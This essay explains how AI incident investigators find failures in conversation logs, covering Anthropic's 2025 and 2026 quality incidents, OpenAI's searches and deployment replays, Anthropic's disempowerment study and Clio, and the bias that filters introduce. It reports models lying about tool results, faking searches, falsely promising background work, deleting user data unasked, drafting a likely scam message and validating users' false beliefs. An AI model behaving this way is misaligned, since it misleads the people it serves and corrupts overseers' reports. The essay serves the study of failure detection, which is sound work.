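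The routing bug affected users unevenly. Once a server of the wrong type had handled a request, the same server was likely to handle the follow-ups, so some users could get poor answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests across servers sent far more of them to the wrong servers. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this period had at least one misrouted message. The share of requests misrouted could have been much smaller. Someone who sends 45 requests, each with an independent 0.8% chance of being misrouted, has a 30% chance of at least one misrouting. But the misrouted requests actually came in runs, so 100 of them might come from only a handful of conversations.

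The early reports were also hard to interpret because the bug affected so few requests. Suppose, with invented rates, that users complain about 1% of normal answers and 5% of misrouted ones. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the overall complaint rate would rise only to 1.03%, and about 4 in every 100 complaints would concern a misrouted request. With 16% misrouted, the rate would rise to 1.64%, and about half of the complaints would concern misrouted requests. At these rates, a prompt set drawn from complaints in early August would have consisted almost entirely of complaints about normal answers.

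Sorting the complaints by model would have separated some of the causes. Of the three bugs, only the compiler bug affected Haiku 3.5, and only the corruption bug affected Opus 4.1. Any of the three could have caused the late-August complaints about Sonnet 4. Of the three, only the routing bug could have contributed to complaints about Sonnet 4 from before 25 August, but it was also hardest to detect in those complaints.

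Anthropic found the compiler bug through Haiku 3.5, but needed user reports to learn that it probably affected other models too. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic status*, quoted a notice of 9 September that listed one bug as affecting Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4 and marked it resolved. *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's log of the incident, records that on 12 September engineers found the same issue affected Opus 3. The complaints about Opus 3 would have been easy to dismiss as leftovers from a problem already fixed.

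Privacy rules made the investigation harder. Anthropic limits how and when engineers can read users' conversations, particularly those that users have not submitted as feedback. The company says this kept engineers from examining the interactions they needed to identify or reproduce the bugs. The limits pushed engineers towards submitted conversations, though they did not ban reading others outright. Submitted conversations are a filtered sample, and engineers had few ordinary ones for comparison. Metadata might have filled part of the gap, because engineers could compare complaint rates across server types without reading any conversations, provided they thought to split the data that way. Anthropic's staff did not immediately connect the jump in complaints on 29 August with that day's routing change.

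An interpretability study of these complaints would probably have failed, however well someone chose the prompts, because it would have rerun the reported conversations on a working copy of the model, where most would have produced normal answers. Any circuit the study proposed for poor answers would not have explained the incident. Before looking inside the model, an investigator needs to check that the failure still occurs when the same text goes through a server that is working correctly.

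### The same pattern in 2026

Anthropic had a similar episode the following spring. The company's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints to three changes in the software around the model. On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code. On 26 March it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in any session that had once been idle for over an hour. On 16 April it added an instruction to keep answers short, which made the model worse at coding. Each change affected different users at different times, and together they looked like "broad, inconsistent degradation".

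The deletion bug made Claude forgetful and repetitive, and Anthropic believes it also explains separate reports of people reaching their usage limits too quickly. A team that sorted complaints by topic would have put these in separate groups and looked for two causes.

Neither internal use nor Anthropic's evaluations reproduced the problems at first. An unrelated internal experiment and a change to how Claude Code displays reasoning hid the deletion bug in most sessions, and engineers needed over a week to find and confirm the cause. Anthropic credits the people who sent reports through the /feedback command or posted specific, reproducible examples online. The most useful hand-picked example is one that fails every time, because engineers can change one thing at a time until the failure disappears. Anthropic's engineers used the same approach on the instruction to be brief, removing lines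 from the system prompt and rerunning a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop.

### Why more complaints don't correct the bias

Collecting more complaints doesn't average out the distortions. In the PRISM experiment by Kawano and colleagues, larger biased samples gave narrower intervals around a wrong average. PRISM contains 68,371 ratings of model responses by 1,500 participants, who scored each one from 1 to 100 and chose the one they preferred. The chosen responses averaged 81.7 and the others 54.1. The biased samples drew chosen responses at 0.54 times the rate of the others.

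If a third of all responses were chosen, the true average would be (81.7 + 2 × 54.1) / 3 = 63.3. The average in the sample would be about (0.54 × 81.7 + 2 × 54.1) / (0.54 + 2) = 60.0. This calculation doesn't depend on the sample size, so the estimate would still be about three points too low with ten times as many ratings.

A formula from the statistician Xiao-Li Meng, whose "Big Data Paradox" Kawano and colleagues cite, shows how a weak preference can do so much damage:

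sample average − true average = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ,

where ρ is the correlation between a response's rating and its presence in the sample, f is the fraction sampled, and σ is the standard deviation of the ratings. With 5% of PRISM sampled, the correlation was 0.029 in size, and the square root is about 4.4, so the error is about 0.13σ. An analyst who believed the sample was random would calculate a 95% margin of error of only about 0.03σ for the overall average from those 3,400 or so ratings. The true value would lie almost four times that far away. If the preference for rejected responses stays the same, a larger f shrinks the square root, but ρ grows to match.

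Kawano and colleagues calculated their intervals for 63 smaller groups, each a combination of a model and a type of conversation. Smaller groups have wider intervals, which are more likely to include the true value despite the bias. An interval for all the ratings together would be narrower, so it would miss the true value even more often.

They also considered whether predictions from an AI judge could correct the estimate. The usual method averages the judge's scores over all responses, then adds the average gap between human and judge scores in the labelled sample. If that sample is biased, the average gap will be biased too. In PRISM, the judge's scores differed by about 5 points between chosen and rejected responses, while people's ratings differed by about 28. On these figures, roughly four fifths of the bias would remain.

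Complaints are likely to distort an incident investigation more than this, because some failures, like the stale files in the invented log, never appear in complaints. Kawano and colleagues recommend combining flagged conversations with a probability sample. An incident team could do this by reading a few hundred random conversations from the same days alongside the complaints.

### Looking for conversations that turn sour

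OpenAI has also looked for failures without waiting for reports. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a search through past ChatGPT conversations from users whose settings allow OpenAI to use their data. Reasoning models look for conversations in which the user's mood gets worse, judge whether ChatGPT did something wrong that might explain the change, and group the problems they find into themes.

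Conversations in which the mood worsened were roughly twice as likely to contain a violation of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. In one, a user asked for an Excel macro to delete selected data, and ChatGPT wrote code that removed entire rows without asking what the user meant. The user lost data and came back annoyed. In another, the model kept promising to finish work in the background, which it could not do, and the user waited for hours. The search could find both conversations without a rating from either user.

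A doubled rate helps a reader, who needs to go through half as many conversations to find each violation. It does much less for recall. If the mood worsens in a share s of conversations, and these are twice as likely as the rest to contain a violation, the share of all violations among them is

2s / (2s + 1 − s) = 2s / (1 + s).

Sheahan does not report s, the share of conversations that soured. If s were 10%, searching only those conversations would cover 18% of the violations, and if it were 5%, less than 10%. She also does not say whether the judges knew which conversations had soured when they looked for violations. A judge asked to explain why a conversation soured may be quicker to find fault with the model, which would inflate the doubled violation rate.

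As a check, Sheahan compared the judges' findings for three models. The judges found GPT-5 less colloquial than GPT-4o, and GPT-5.1 better than GPT-5 at following instructions, which matched public comments and release notes. This is good evidence that the method detects real differences, but weaker evidence that it finds failures nobody has noticed, because users had already noticed many of these differences.

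She also tested judges on a collection of production conversations and attempts by people to provoke bad behaviour. GPT-5 was better than OpenAI's earlier reasoning models, o3 and o1, at finding real problems without raising false alarms. Problems were far more common in the collection than in ordinary traffic, so the judges would raise more false alarms for each real problem in production.

The method has an obvious gap for flattery, the problem with the GPT-4o update, because a user who enjoys it becomes more cheerful. It can also miss harm to someone outside the conversation. Sheahan gives the example of a user who wanted help rewriting messages that pleaded with another person for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. ChatGPT first advised against asking for money but then wrote the message. The judge flagged the conversation because the user's drafts described the user's distress,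 which Sheahan calls "a fortunate catch". It would probably not have flagged a scammer whose drafts sounded calm.

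## Automated filters: Anthropic's study of disempowering conversations

Sheahan's search at OpenAI concentrated on conversations in which the user's mood had soured. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Anthropic, started from a random sample of consumer conversations. A small language model discarded most of them, and a stronger model classified the rest. The aim was to measure how often Claude weakens people's hold on their own beliefs, values and decisions, which the researchers call disempowerment. They weren't looking for its cause, but incident teams filter logs in much the same way.

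The team distinguished three kinds of harm. In reality distortion, the model endorses a false or unfounded belief, for example that a neighbour is spying on the user through the television. In value judgment distortion, the user lets the model make a moral judgment for them, such as whether a partner is abusive. In action distortion, the model makes personal decisions for the user, or writes messages that the user sends unchanged. The team could rarely tell from logs what users valued or what they did after the chat, so it mainly rated each conversation's potential to cause these harms. It also rated four conditions that might make harm more likely, including emotional attachment to the model and personal crisis.

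### From 1.5 million conversations to a few thousand

The team drew 1,499,397 conversations at random from Claude.ai's consumer traffic between 12 and 19 December 2025 and screened them with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. The team told it to exclude only plain tool use, such as debugging code or looking up facts, and attempts to misuse Claude, and to keep anything doubtful. It kept 110,233 conversations, or 7.35%. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each of these as none, mild, moderate or severe on all seven scales. To see what the conversations had in common, the team used Clio, an Anthropic tool that summarises groups of similar conversations without showing researchers any single one.

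The rates come from Anthropic's account of the study, and the counts in the last column come from the paper. A conversation can appear in more than one row.

| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe | Moderate or severe conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | 7,200 |
| Value judgment distortion | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | 7,883 |
| Action distortion | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 13,172 |

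The rates depended heavily on the topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion. In software development, which made up about 40% of the traffic, the figure was below 1%.

Some conversations also contained signs that harm had already happened. In 0.048% the user appeared to have adopted a false belief, and in 0.018% the user regretted acting on the model's advice. Sharma and colleagues treat these figures as lower bounds, because a person who regrets sending a message may never come back to say so.

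### How users rated these conversations

The team ran the same classifiers on 563,612 conversations that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Users gave a thumbs-up to 79.8% of them. For each kind of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential for it had a higher thumbs-up rate than that average.

Ratings fell below the average when users showed regret over an action or a moral judgment they had taken from the model, but users who had adopted a false belief still rated the conversation favourably. An investigator using thumbs-down ratings would therefore find some of the messages people regretted sending, but few of the delusions. The evidence for the drop in ratings is weaker for moral judgments, because the team had found no genuine example of that kind when tuning the classifier. The comparison also does not show how the same user would have rated a more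 careful answer.

Moderate and severe cases became more common in the rated conversations over the year, rising sharply around June 2025. The team used rated conversations to track this change because Anthropic deletes ordinary ones too soon. The rise may have occurred because better models produced fewer coding failures for users to rate, which left personal conversations as a larger share of the rated ones. But the rise also appeared within the riskiest topics, so a change in the mix of topics can't explain all of it. The people giving ratings may also have changed, and the team could not separate these causes.

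### What the validation covered

To check Opus's ratings, one person rated 50 conversations on the seven scales. Opus matched the person's level exactly in 74% of the 350 ratings and came within one level in 96%. The 96% figure is easy to reach on a four-level scale, because a classifier that always answered "mild" would be more than one level out only on the severe cases.

Ratings that are off by one level can change the counts a great deal. Suppose 1 in 60 conversations is truly mild for reality distortion, and the classifier rates one in ten of those as moderate. That error alone would add 0.17% of all conversations to the moderate group, about a third of the 0.48% that Opus placed at moderate or severe.

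The 50 conversations came from the rated English conversations, with extra cases that an earlier classifier had labeled severe. This is a sensible way to test the ratings of rare, serious cases, but it can't show how often such cases occur among conversations that look harmless, because any sample of 50 contains too few of them.

To test Haiku, the team ran it and Opus on 5,000 rated conversations. Haiku excluded 12.07% of the conversations that Opus rated moderate or severe on at least one scale, so its recall was about 88% with Opus as the standard. The test does not count failures that both models overlooked. The rated conversations also differed from ordinary traffic. Haiku let through 21.6% of them but only 7.35% of the December sample, so its recall in ordinary traffic could be higher or lower.

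The 12% is also an average, which Sharma and colleagues break down by scale and severity but not by the mechanism that produced the distortion. Readers therefore can't tell whether Haiku almost always missed a particular mechanism.

### What a filter does to the mix of mechanisms

In a hypothetical example, an assistant has a million conversations, and 2,000 of them leave the user with a false belief. In 1,000 of these, the assistant agrees excitedly with a suspicion the user already had. In the other 1,000, it makes up a statistic in a calm answer to a factual question. A filter for emotional intensity flags 90% of the excited agreements, 10% of the made-up statistics, and 0.1% of the harmless conversations.

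| | In the log | Flagged | Unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excited agreement | 1,000 | 900 | 100 |
| Made-up statistic | 1,000 | 100 | 900 |
| No failure | 998,000 | 998 | 997,002 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 1,998 | 998,002 |

Made-up statistics are half of the failures in the log and a tenth of the failures in the flagged group. In general, a filter multiplies the odds between two mechanisms by the ratio of its recalls:

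odds among flagged failures = odds in the log × (recall for A / recall for B).

The ratio here is 9, so if made-up statistics were actually nine times as common as excited agreements, the two would appear equally often among the flagged failures.

A stronger classifier placed after the filter doesn't restore the balance. Even a perfect one would remove just the 998 harmless conversations, leaving 900 agreements and 100 made-up statistics. If it instead catches 90% of the agreements and 10% of the statistics, as the filter did, it leaves 810 and 10. An interpretability researcher who then drew 50 failures for her prompt set would have a better than even chance of getting no made-up statistics. With a perfect classifier she would get about five. Those five would have a tenth of the weight when she averaged attribution scores over the set, so her circuit could easily leave out the components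 behind made-up statistics.

This could have affected one of the study's findings. Sharma and colleagues found that, in the reality distortions, the model usually validated what the user already believed and rarely fabricated information outright. Their definition of severe reality distortion includes fabricated information, and Haiku was supposed to pass on any conversation with fake statistics or invented citations. But its instructions also told it to exclude factual questions and answers. Haiku had to recognise a fake to pass it on, and a plausible fake in a short factual answer looks like a correct answer. Opus could have missed the same fakes in the validation. Fabrication may be as rare as the study found, but the filter would have made it look rare even if it wasn't.

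Filters can also miss failures that build up slowly. Anthropic says that its current safeguards work mainly on individual exchanges and may miss patterns that emerge over a long conversation. If every message in such a conversation looks harmless, a filter that checks messages one at a time won't flag it, and the conversation won't reach the investigator.

### Why misses are hard to find

In the invented log, a reviewer who reads 200 flagged conversations will find about 100 false positives, but if she reads 200 unflagged conversations, she has only an 18% chance of finding any missed failures. The log contains about as many misses as false positives, but the misses are spread over 500 times as many conversations.

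The same was true of the Anthropic study. Opus reread every conversation that Haiku passed on, which removed Haiku's false positives, but neither model rechecked the 1,389,164 conversations Haiku had excluded. If Haiku missed 11.7% of moderate and severe distortions, as it did in the rated conversations, the excluded group contained between 1,700 and 3,700 of them. The range is wide because the paper does not report how many conversations are counted in more than one row. In a random sample of the excluded group, about one in every 370 to 800 conversations would contain such a distortion.

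Missed cases alone can bias a study's results, even when a check of the flagged group finds almost no errors. To compare pay for remote and other jobs, Farahat (2026), in *Who Is the Regression About?*, used a language model to label 35,618 LinkedIn job postings as remote or not. The model wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of the postings that were not remote, but it missed 55% of those that were. It tended to catch remote jobs when remote work was mentioned at the top of a short posting, and to miss them when it was mentioned once in a long one. Long postings were for better-paid jobs, so the remote jobs it missed paid about 8% more than comparable ones it caught.

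Using these labels, Farahat estimated that remote jobs paid about 9% more than similar jobs on site. Correcting the labels with an audit raised the estimate to about 15%. Removing the misses eliminated the bias, while removing the false positives did not reduce it. Most of the bias came from which postings the model missed, since about two thirds of it disappeared when Farahat kept the number of misses the same but chose them at random.

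This result comes from a single dataset, and Farahat shows when it reverses. If a label's errors are random and its target is rare, false positives cause most of the bias. Misses cause most of it once the missed cases differ enough from the caught ones. So false positives may well be the bigger problem for an investigator who wants to count a rare failure. Selective misses are worse for one who is choosing conversations to search for causes, because she can discard a false positive when she reads it but can't study a conversation she never receives.

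### Hard cases give the wrong accuracy

Reviewers often test a filter on the conversations they found difficult. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, measured how much this changes the result. Six models answered questions about nonexistent cities, films and scientists, then received various follow-up prompts. An automatic scorer flagged responses that made unsupported claims. Crayton audited the scorer once on a sample that deliberately included many difficult responses and once on a representative sample with equal numbers from every model and prompt.

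On 81 hard responses to a prompt that neutrally asked the model to reconsider, the scorer's precision (the share of its flags that were right) was .667. In the representative audit, the same scorer's precision was .958, or 23 correct flags out of 24. The representative figure is uncertain, with a 95% interval from about .80 to .99, and another language model supplied the labels that Crayton treated as correct. Still, the hard sample would have made a fairly good scorer look poor. A team that tested its filter on only the most glaring failures would probably overestimate how well it works.

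Accuracy can also differ between the groups an investigator wants to compare. In Crayton's representative audit, the scorer's false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% across the prompts, although its overall accuracy looked good. The effect on a comparison follows from a short formula. If p is a group's true failure rate, α is the share of harmless responses that the scorer flags, and β is the share of failures it misses, then the scorer misstates the group's failure rate by

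b = α(1 − p) − βp.

The error in the difference between two groups is the difference between their values of b, which can be nonzero even when α and β are the same for both groups. Suppose that failures rise from 10% to 30% of conversations after a product launch, and that a filter flags 2% of harmless conversations and misses 40% of failures in both periods. The flagged share rises from 7.8% to 19.4%, an increase of 11.6 percentage points, while the true increase is 20 points.

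Scoring errors can also make a prompt appear to have an effect. One of Crayton's prompts expressed confidence that the model knew the answer. On 300 matched cases, the automatic scorer found 9.3 points more unsupported claims after this prompt than after the neutral one. The language model that supplied the reference labels found 2.3 points more, a difference that could have been due to chance.

### Checking the unflagged conversations

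An investigator can measure what a filter misses by sampling the unflagged group, as Dubois and colleagues advise. In the invented log, a random 5,000 of the 998,002 unflagged conversations would contain about five failures, of which four or five would be made-up statistics. Five cases are enough to show that the mechanism exists, but too few to estimate its size well. Each case represents about 200 conversations, and about 93% of such samples would contain between two and nine failures, giving estimates of 400 to 1,800 missed failures.

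She can do better by guessing where the misses are. Suppose 50,000 of the unflagged conversations quote a statistic, and 720 of the 900 missed statistics are among them. If she reads 3,000 of those and 2,000 of the rest, she can expect to find about 43 made-up statistics in the first group, which is enough for a prompt set. She still has to read some of the rest in case her guess is wrong, and each failure she found there would represent 474 conversations. Farahat's audit also covered both flagged and unflagged postings, with the closest reading where missed remote jobs were most likely. Most of its remaining uncertainty came from the largest unflagged group, where each posting read could represent 300.

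She also needs to record the inclusion probability of every conversation she checks, so that she can weight the results to represent all the traffic. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (Ao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) considers a company that scores customer-service transcripts with a language model and has people audit some of the scores. If the auditors pick transcripts with uncertain scores and treat them as typical, their average can stay wrong even with infinitely many audits. Ao and colleagues correct this by weighting the audited scores, and they keep the rate of routine review above zero.

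Many teams would start by reviewing conversations that scored just below the filter's threshold, which is a good way to find near misses of a kind the filter already recognises. But a calm answer with a made-up statistic would probably score close to zero, so a reviewer would find it only by also sampling the lowest-scoring conversations.

The reviewers should not know which conversations the filter flagged, because they may look harder for faults in those. Farahat hid salaries from the people and models that judged whether a job was remote. The relationship between salary and these judgments was about three times as steep when salaries were visible as when they were hidden. Farahat calls this difference suggestive, not conclusive.

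Anthropic could have done a small version of this audit by running Opus on a random 20,000 of the excluded conversations, which would have added less than a fifth to the number Opus processed. If Haiku's recall was the same as in the rated conversations, Opus would have found between 25 and 54 missed cases. A much larger number would have meant that the filter did worse on ordinary traffic. The audit would still have missed failures that Opus can't recognise. Finding those requires people to read ordinary conversations, which the study's privacy safeguards ruled out.

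## Privacy limits: replayed and summarised conversations

Staff at an AI company can still learn from conversations they are not allowed to read. They can strip out identifying details, run the conversations through a model again and count how often it fails, as OpenAI does with Deployment Simulation. They can also have a model summarise the conversations in groups and read only the summaries, as Anthropic did with Clio in its disempowerment study. Neither company built its system to investigate incidents, but an investigator who can't open the logs would have to use similar methods.

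### Which conversations each method can reach

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports tests on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, dated from August 2025 to March 2026, with the company's GPT-5-series reasoning models. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) gives the rules on which conversations were eligible. The rules for Clio, which Anthropic now calls Anthropic Insights, are in *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) and in Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), which covers three studies for outside researchers.

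| Conversations | Deployment Simulation | Clio research runs |
|---|---|---|
| Users who don't allow their data to be used to improve models | Out | Out of the 2026 Claude Code study; no such rule stated for Claude.ai |
| Temporary chats | Out | No rule stated |
| Deleted chats | No rule stated | Gone from storage within 30 days of deletion |
| Business customers | ChatGPT Enterprise and API out | Team, Enterprise and API out |
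| Customers with zero data retention | Out, with the rest of the API and Enterprise traffic | Out, and also out of Anthropic's separate safety runs |
| Chats with attached files | Out | No rule stated |
| Coding agents | Codex out of the main test; employees' sessions tested separately | Claude Code studied separately |

Weighting cannot make up for the conversations that these rules exclude. OpenAI's replay also leaves out attachments because of technical limits in its pipeline, not for privacy, but the effect on the sample is the same. If a model misreads attached spreadsheets, the replay will not show the failure, however many conversations the company samples. Williams and colleagues say their rates best represent the filtered traffic.

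### Replaying conversations through a new model

Williams and colleagues wanted to forecast how often a new model would misbehave after release. Software first removed account identifiers and other identifying details from recent traffic. The team then drew user messages uniformly at random, kept each conversation up to the chosen message, and had the new model write the next reply. A grader, GPT-5 Thinking, checked each new reply for 20 kinds of failure. After the release, the team ran the same grader on real traffic and compared the rates.

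Across the GPT-5-series releases, the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. The table shows four of the GPT-5.4 forecasts, in failures per 100,000 replies.

| Failure | GPT-5.2 in production | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Claiming to work in the background | 16.0 | 12.1 | 8.3 |
| Stating as fact what its reasoning marks as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
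| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its browser tool as a calculator but acts as though it had run a search. The forecast for this behaviour was 21 times too low, and it predicted a fall when the rate in fact tripled. By contrast, the replay correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple.

Among the failures whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts got the direction right in 84% of cases. For the kinds of failure that OpenAI also tests with deliberately difficult prompts, the replay got the direction right in 12 of 13 such cases, while the difficult prompts did so in 7. For GPT-5.4, the replay did better than assuming no change on only 11 of 20 kinds of failure, and its average score was no better.

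The GPT-5.4 forecasts were only partly made in advance. The team registered a set on 6 March 2026, improved its pipeline after the release, and registered a new set on 20 April, before anyone on the team had looked at the real rates. It later corrected two errors in the comparison figures, and both corrections made the replay look worse.

### Separating the model from its surroundings

To explain the large errors, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. Since the model and the mix of conversations were the same, any difference from the production rate had to come from the replay itself or from chance. They found that the worst errors came mostly from the replay. Without the errors from replay, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They suspect the main cause was generating replies with a different pipeline from the one that serves users,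 which they have since fixed.

An incident investigator could use the same test before studying a model's internals. If a replay of the failing model produces far fewer failures than production did, something outside the model and the conversation text is contributing to the failures, as in Anthropic's 2025 infrastructure bugs. The replay would also give her few cases to study. At the forecast rate, 200,000 replayed messages contain three or four examples of calculator hacking, while the same number from production contained about 70.

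Replay is less faithful when the model uses tools. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls, each depending on files and services that have since changed. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second model simulate the tools' responses, and tested this simulator on roughly 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees used Codex. They gave it the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool calls and read-only access to network services.

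They then showed another model pairs of sessions, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. It chose the simulated session 11.6% of the time without the extra material and 49.5% of the time, close to chance, with all of it.

The original session lets the simulator repeat a temporary service failure. This matters because, as Williams and colleagues note, unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehaviour. In the invented log of false save claims, mechanism A begins when the saving tool returns an error. A replay in which the tool always worked would contain no cases of A, although A caused 90% of the false claims.

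The published method also has the new model write only one reply, at the end of a conversation that an older model conducted. Preliminary experiments with several replies did not noticeably improve the rates. But a failure that builds over many replies, such as a model growing steadily more flattering, may depend on the new model's own earlier answers, which the replay lacks. Neither account says whether the replay includes ChatGPT's memory of the user. If it doesn't, the replay would miss failures that depend on memory, such as the cases where OpenAI found that memory worsened sycophancy.

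### How rare a failure replay can find

OpenAI says that the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. It sampled 200,000 conversations from each of the three deployments before GPT-5.4. If a failure occurs once in 200,000 messages, a sample of that many messages would contain one instance on average and none 37% of the time.

To discover a new kind of failure, the team set itself a stricter standard. It assumed that its automated audit would notice any new failure that appeared at least ten times in the sample, and allowed for up to ten new kinds. For an overall 5% risk of missing one, each kind could have at most a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times:

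Pr[Binomial(N, θ) < 10] ≤ 0.05 / 10,

where N is the number of replies sampled and θ is the failure's true rate. This requires an average of about 20 appearances. With N of about 700,000, θ is 20 / 700,000, or about one in 35,000.

The rule of three would give a much lower bound, 3 / 700,000, or about one in 233,000. It applies when a reader would recognise a single case, but an audit looking for something nobody has described yet probably needs several similar cases. There is little evidence that ten are enough. The audit would have found calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 before release, but Williams and colleagues call this limited evidence because it concerns one fairly common behaviour.

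They suggest stratified sampling for rarer failures, but warn that it may not help if a new model has abilities that old conversations never use.

### Summaries in place of conversations

Clio summarises conversations instead of replaying them. A small model reads each conversation and answers a set question about it, such as what the user wanted, in at most two sentences. It is instructed to leave out personal details and all proper nouns. Clio then turns each answer into a list of 768 numbers that represents its meaning, and uses the standard k-means algorithm to group answers whose numbers are close together.

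Clio then drops groups that contain too few conversations or accounts. For each remaining group, a stronger model reads 50 randomly chosen answers, along with 50 similar answers from outside the group, and writes a name and a two-sentence description. Another model call scores the description for privacy from 1 to 5, and Clio removes it if the score is below 3. Staff see the size of each group and the descriptions, arranged from broad topics to narrow ones.

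In a check on 5,000 conversations, Tamkin and colleagues found private information in about 10% of the raw text, 1.5% of the individual answers and none of the group descriptions. Manual reviewers judged 93% of the summaries of random conversations to be accurate. The main fault was that summaries of long conversations on several topics omitted some requests. In the invented log, the stale-file failures all occur in long conversations.

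Summaries can still help an investigator decide where to look. Tamkin and colleagues had Claude score 500,000 conversations for how concerning they were, then compared each group's average score with the share that Anthropic's safety classifiers had flagged. If a group had a high score but a low share of flagged conversations, the classifiers were probably missing concerning ones. For example, they often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit text, and flagged 31% of one group of unrestricted role-play. An investigator could sample more heavily from such groups without first reading any conversations, though the comparison relies on Claude's scores being right.

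Anthropic warns that if a question requires the model to name a problem in every conversation, the model will name one, however small, and the groups will make problems look more common than they are. It advises including an answer such as "nothing notable".

### What a minimum cluster size hides

Tamkin and colleagues don't give the minimums when they describe Clio's privacy protections, and neither does Anthropic's 2026 account. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) uses 50 conversations as an example, but that figure doesn't come from Anthropic. Anthropic says the minimum keeps Clio from exposing low-frequency topics, which might be specific to individuals. A rare mechanism is also a low-frequency topic, so the minimum could hide it from an investigator.

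If a run samples n conversations and drops groups smaller than m, a kind of failure will usually appear only if its share of the traffic is above m/n. Each of the 2026 studies sampled about 250,000 conversations, so with a minimum group size of 50, a failure would usually have to occur in at least one conversation in 5,000 to appear.

In the invented log of 10 million conversations, a sample of 250,000 would contain about 450 cases of the ignored tool error (A), 40 of the missing tool call (B) and 10 of the stale file (C). Even if Clio put each mechanism in its own group, B would reach 50 cases only about 7% of the time and C almost never, so the report would probably describe only A.

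Privacy testers could not identify any user from the 2026 results, but they did link one group to a popular open-source project. Anthropic plans to raise its minimums "substantially" in future studies. If the minimum rose to 500, A would usually disappear too.

A larger sample would let even rarer problems pass the minimum. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that a run costs $48.81 per 100,000 conversations at 2024 prices. At that rate, a run on 2.5 million conversations would cost about $1,200 and contain about 100 stale-file cases, enough to pass a minimum of 50.

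Clio would probably not put those cases in one group, because it usually groups conversations by what the user asked for, and people with stale files asked for help with reports, budgets and novels. If these cases made up 1% of a group about editing reports, a random sample of 50 answers from that group would include at least one of them about 40% of the time. Even then, the group's description could leave the failure out, because it covers what the answers have in common. Grouping conversations by a question about the failure itself would work better, but someone would have to suspect the failure first.

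The minimum on accounts also removes failures concentrated among a few users. Sixty failures from five heavy users would pass a minimum of 50 conversations but not a minimum of 50 accounts.

Sometimes a reader can work out a hidden count. Anthropic gives the example of a group of 100 conversations in which 70% showed low frustration and 29% medium, so the remaining one must have shown high frustration. An investigator would learn from this that the conversation exists, but not what it says.

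Differential privacy replaces a minimum size with a mathematical guarantee. In its standard form, adding or removing one person's data changes the probability of any output by at most a factor of e^ε, where ε is a small number that the designer chooses. For k people, the factor is at most e^(kε). If ε is 0.1 and three people in the sample encountered a failure, any given report can be at most 1.35 times as likely as it would be if none of them had contributed data. The guarantee therefore hides rare failure mechanisms by design. Tamkin and colleagues thought differential privacy was difficult to apply to the free text that Clio produces, but Annamalai and colleagues name a system, Urania, that offers formal guarantees.

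These limits apply to research. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* says that its safety systems use a different version, and that a small number of authorised staff can link the results to individual accounts. According to Tamkin and colleagues, this version uses neither the minimum sizes nor the final privacy check, so an incident team with that access could see the small groups. But they say that Clio is not useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse, because it looks for patterns across many conversations.

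### Why an interpretability study needs the exact text

A language model divides its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a set of numbers for each token at each layer. Changing the words changes these numbers and the attribution scores computed from them, and the model may not fail at all.

Tamkin and colleagues use a public conversation to show how much a summary leaves out. The user wrote, "how can solve gpu consume when use trainer.train for finetuning llm". Clio summarised this as a request for code or guidance on reducing GPU consumption when fine-tuning a large language model. The summary is accurate but omits the unusual grammar and the function name. If either had triggered a failure, a researcher who wrote new prompts from the summary would probably not reproduce it. Published examples have the same problem. Sheahan translated some of the misbehaviour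 she found at OpenAI into English, removed direct quotations and rephrased the judges' findings to match, so outsiders can understand the failures but can't rerun them.

A replayed conversation includes the text with identifying details removed. If the model fails during the replay, a researcher can study the exact redacted input that produced the failure. She can't tell from the replay whether the model would also have failed on the original text, or whether a failure on the original would recur on the redacted text.

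Redaction could introduce a failure or remove one. If a user has one file named after Maria and another named after Daniel, and the software replaces both names with the same placeholder, the model may confuse two files that it would otherwise have told apart. If the software removes the filename that led the model to mistake an old save for a new one, the failure may disappear. Replacing each name consistently with a different invented one would keep the files distinct, but it could still change how many tokens the name takes up and how familiar it is to the model.

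Redaction distorts the sample most if the researcher keeps only the conversations that still fail afterwards. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 of 100 failures come from a mechanism that depends on names and 60 from one that doesn't. If 20% of the first group and 90% of the second still fail after redaction, the researcher keeps 8 and 54. The name-dependent mechanism falls from 40% of the prompt set to 13%, and nothing in the remaining text shows that it was ever more common.

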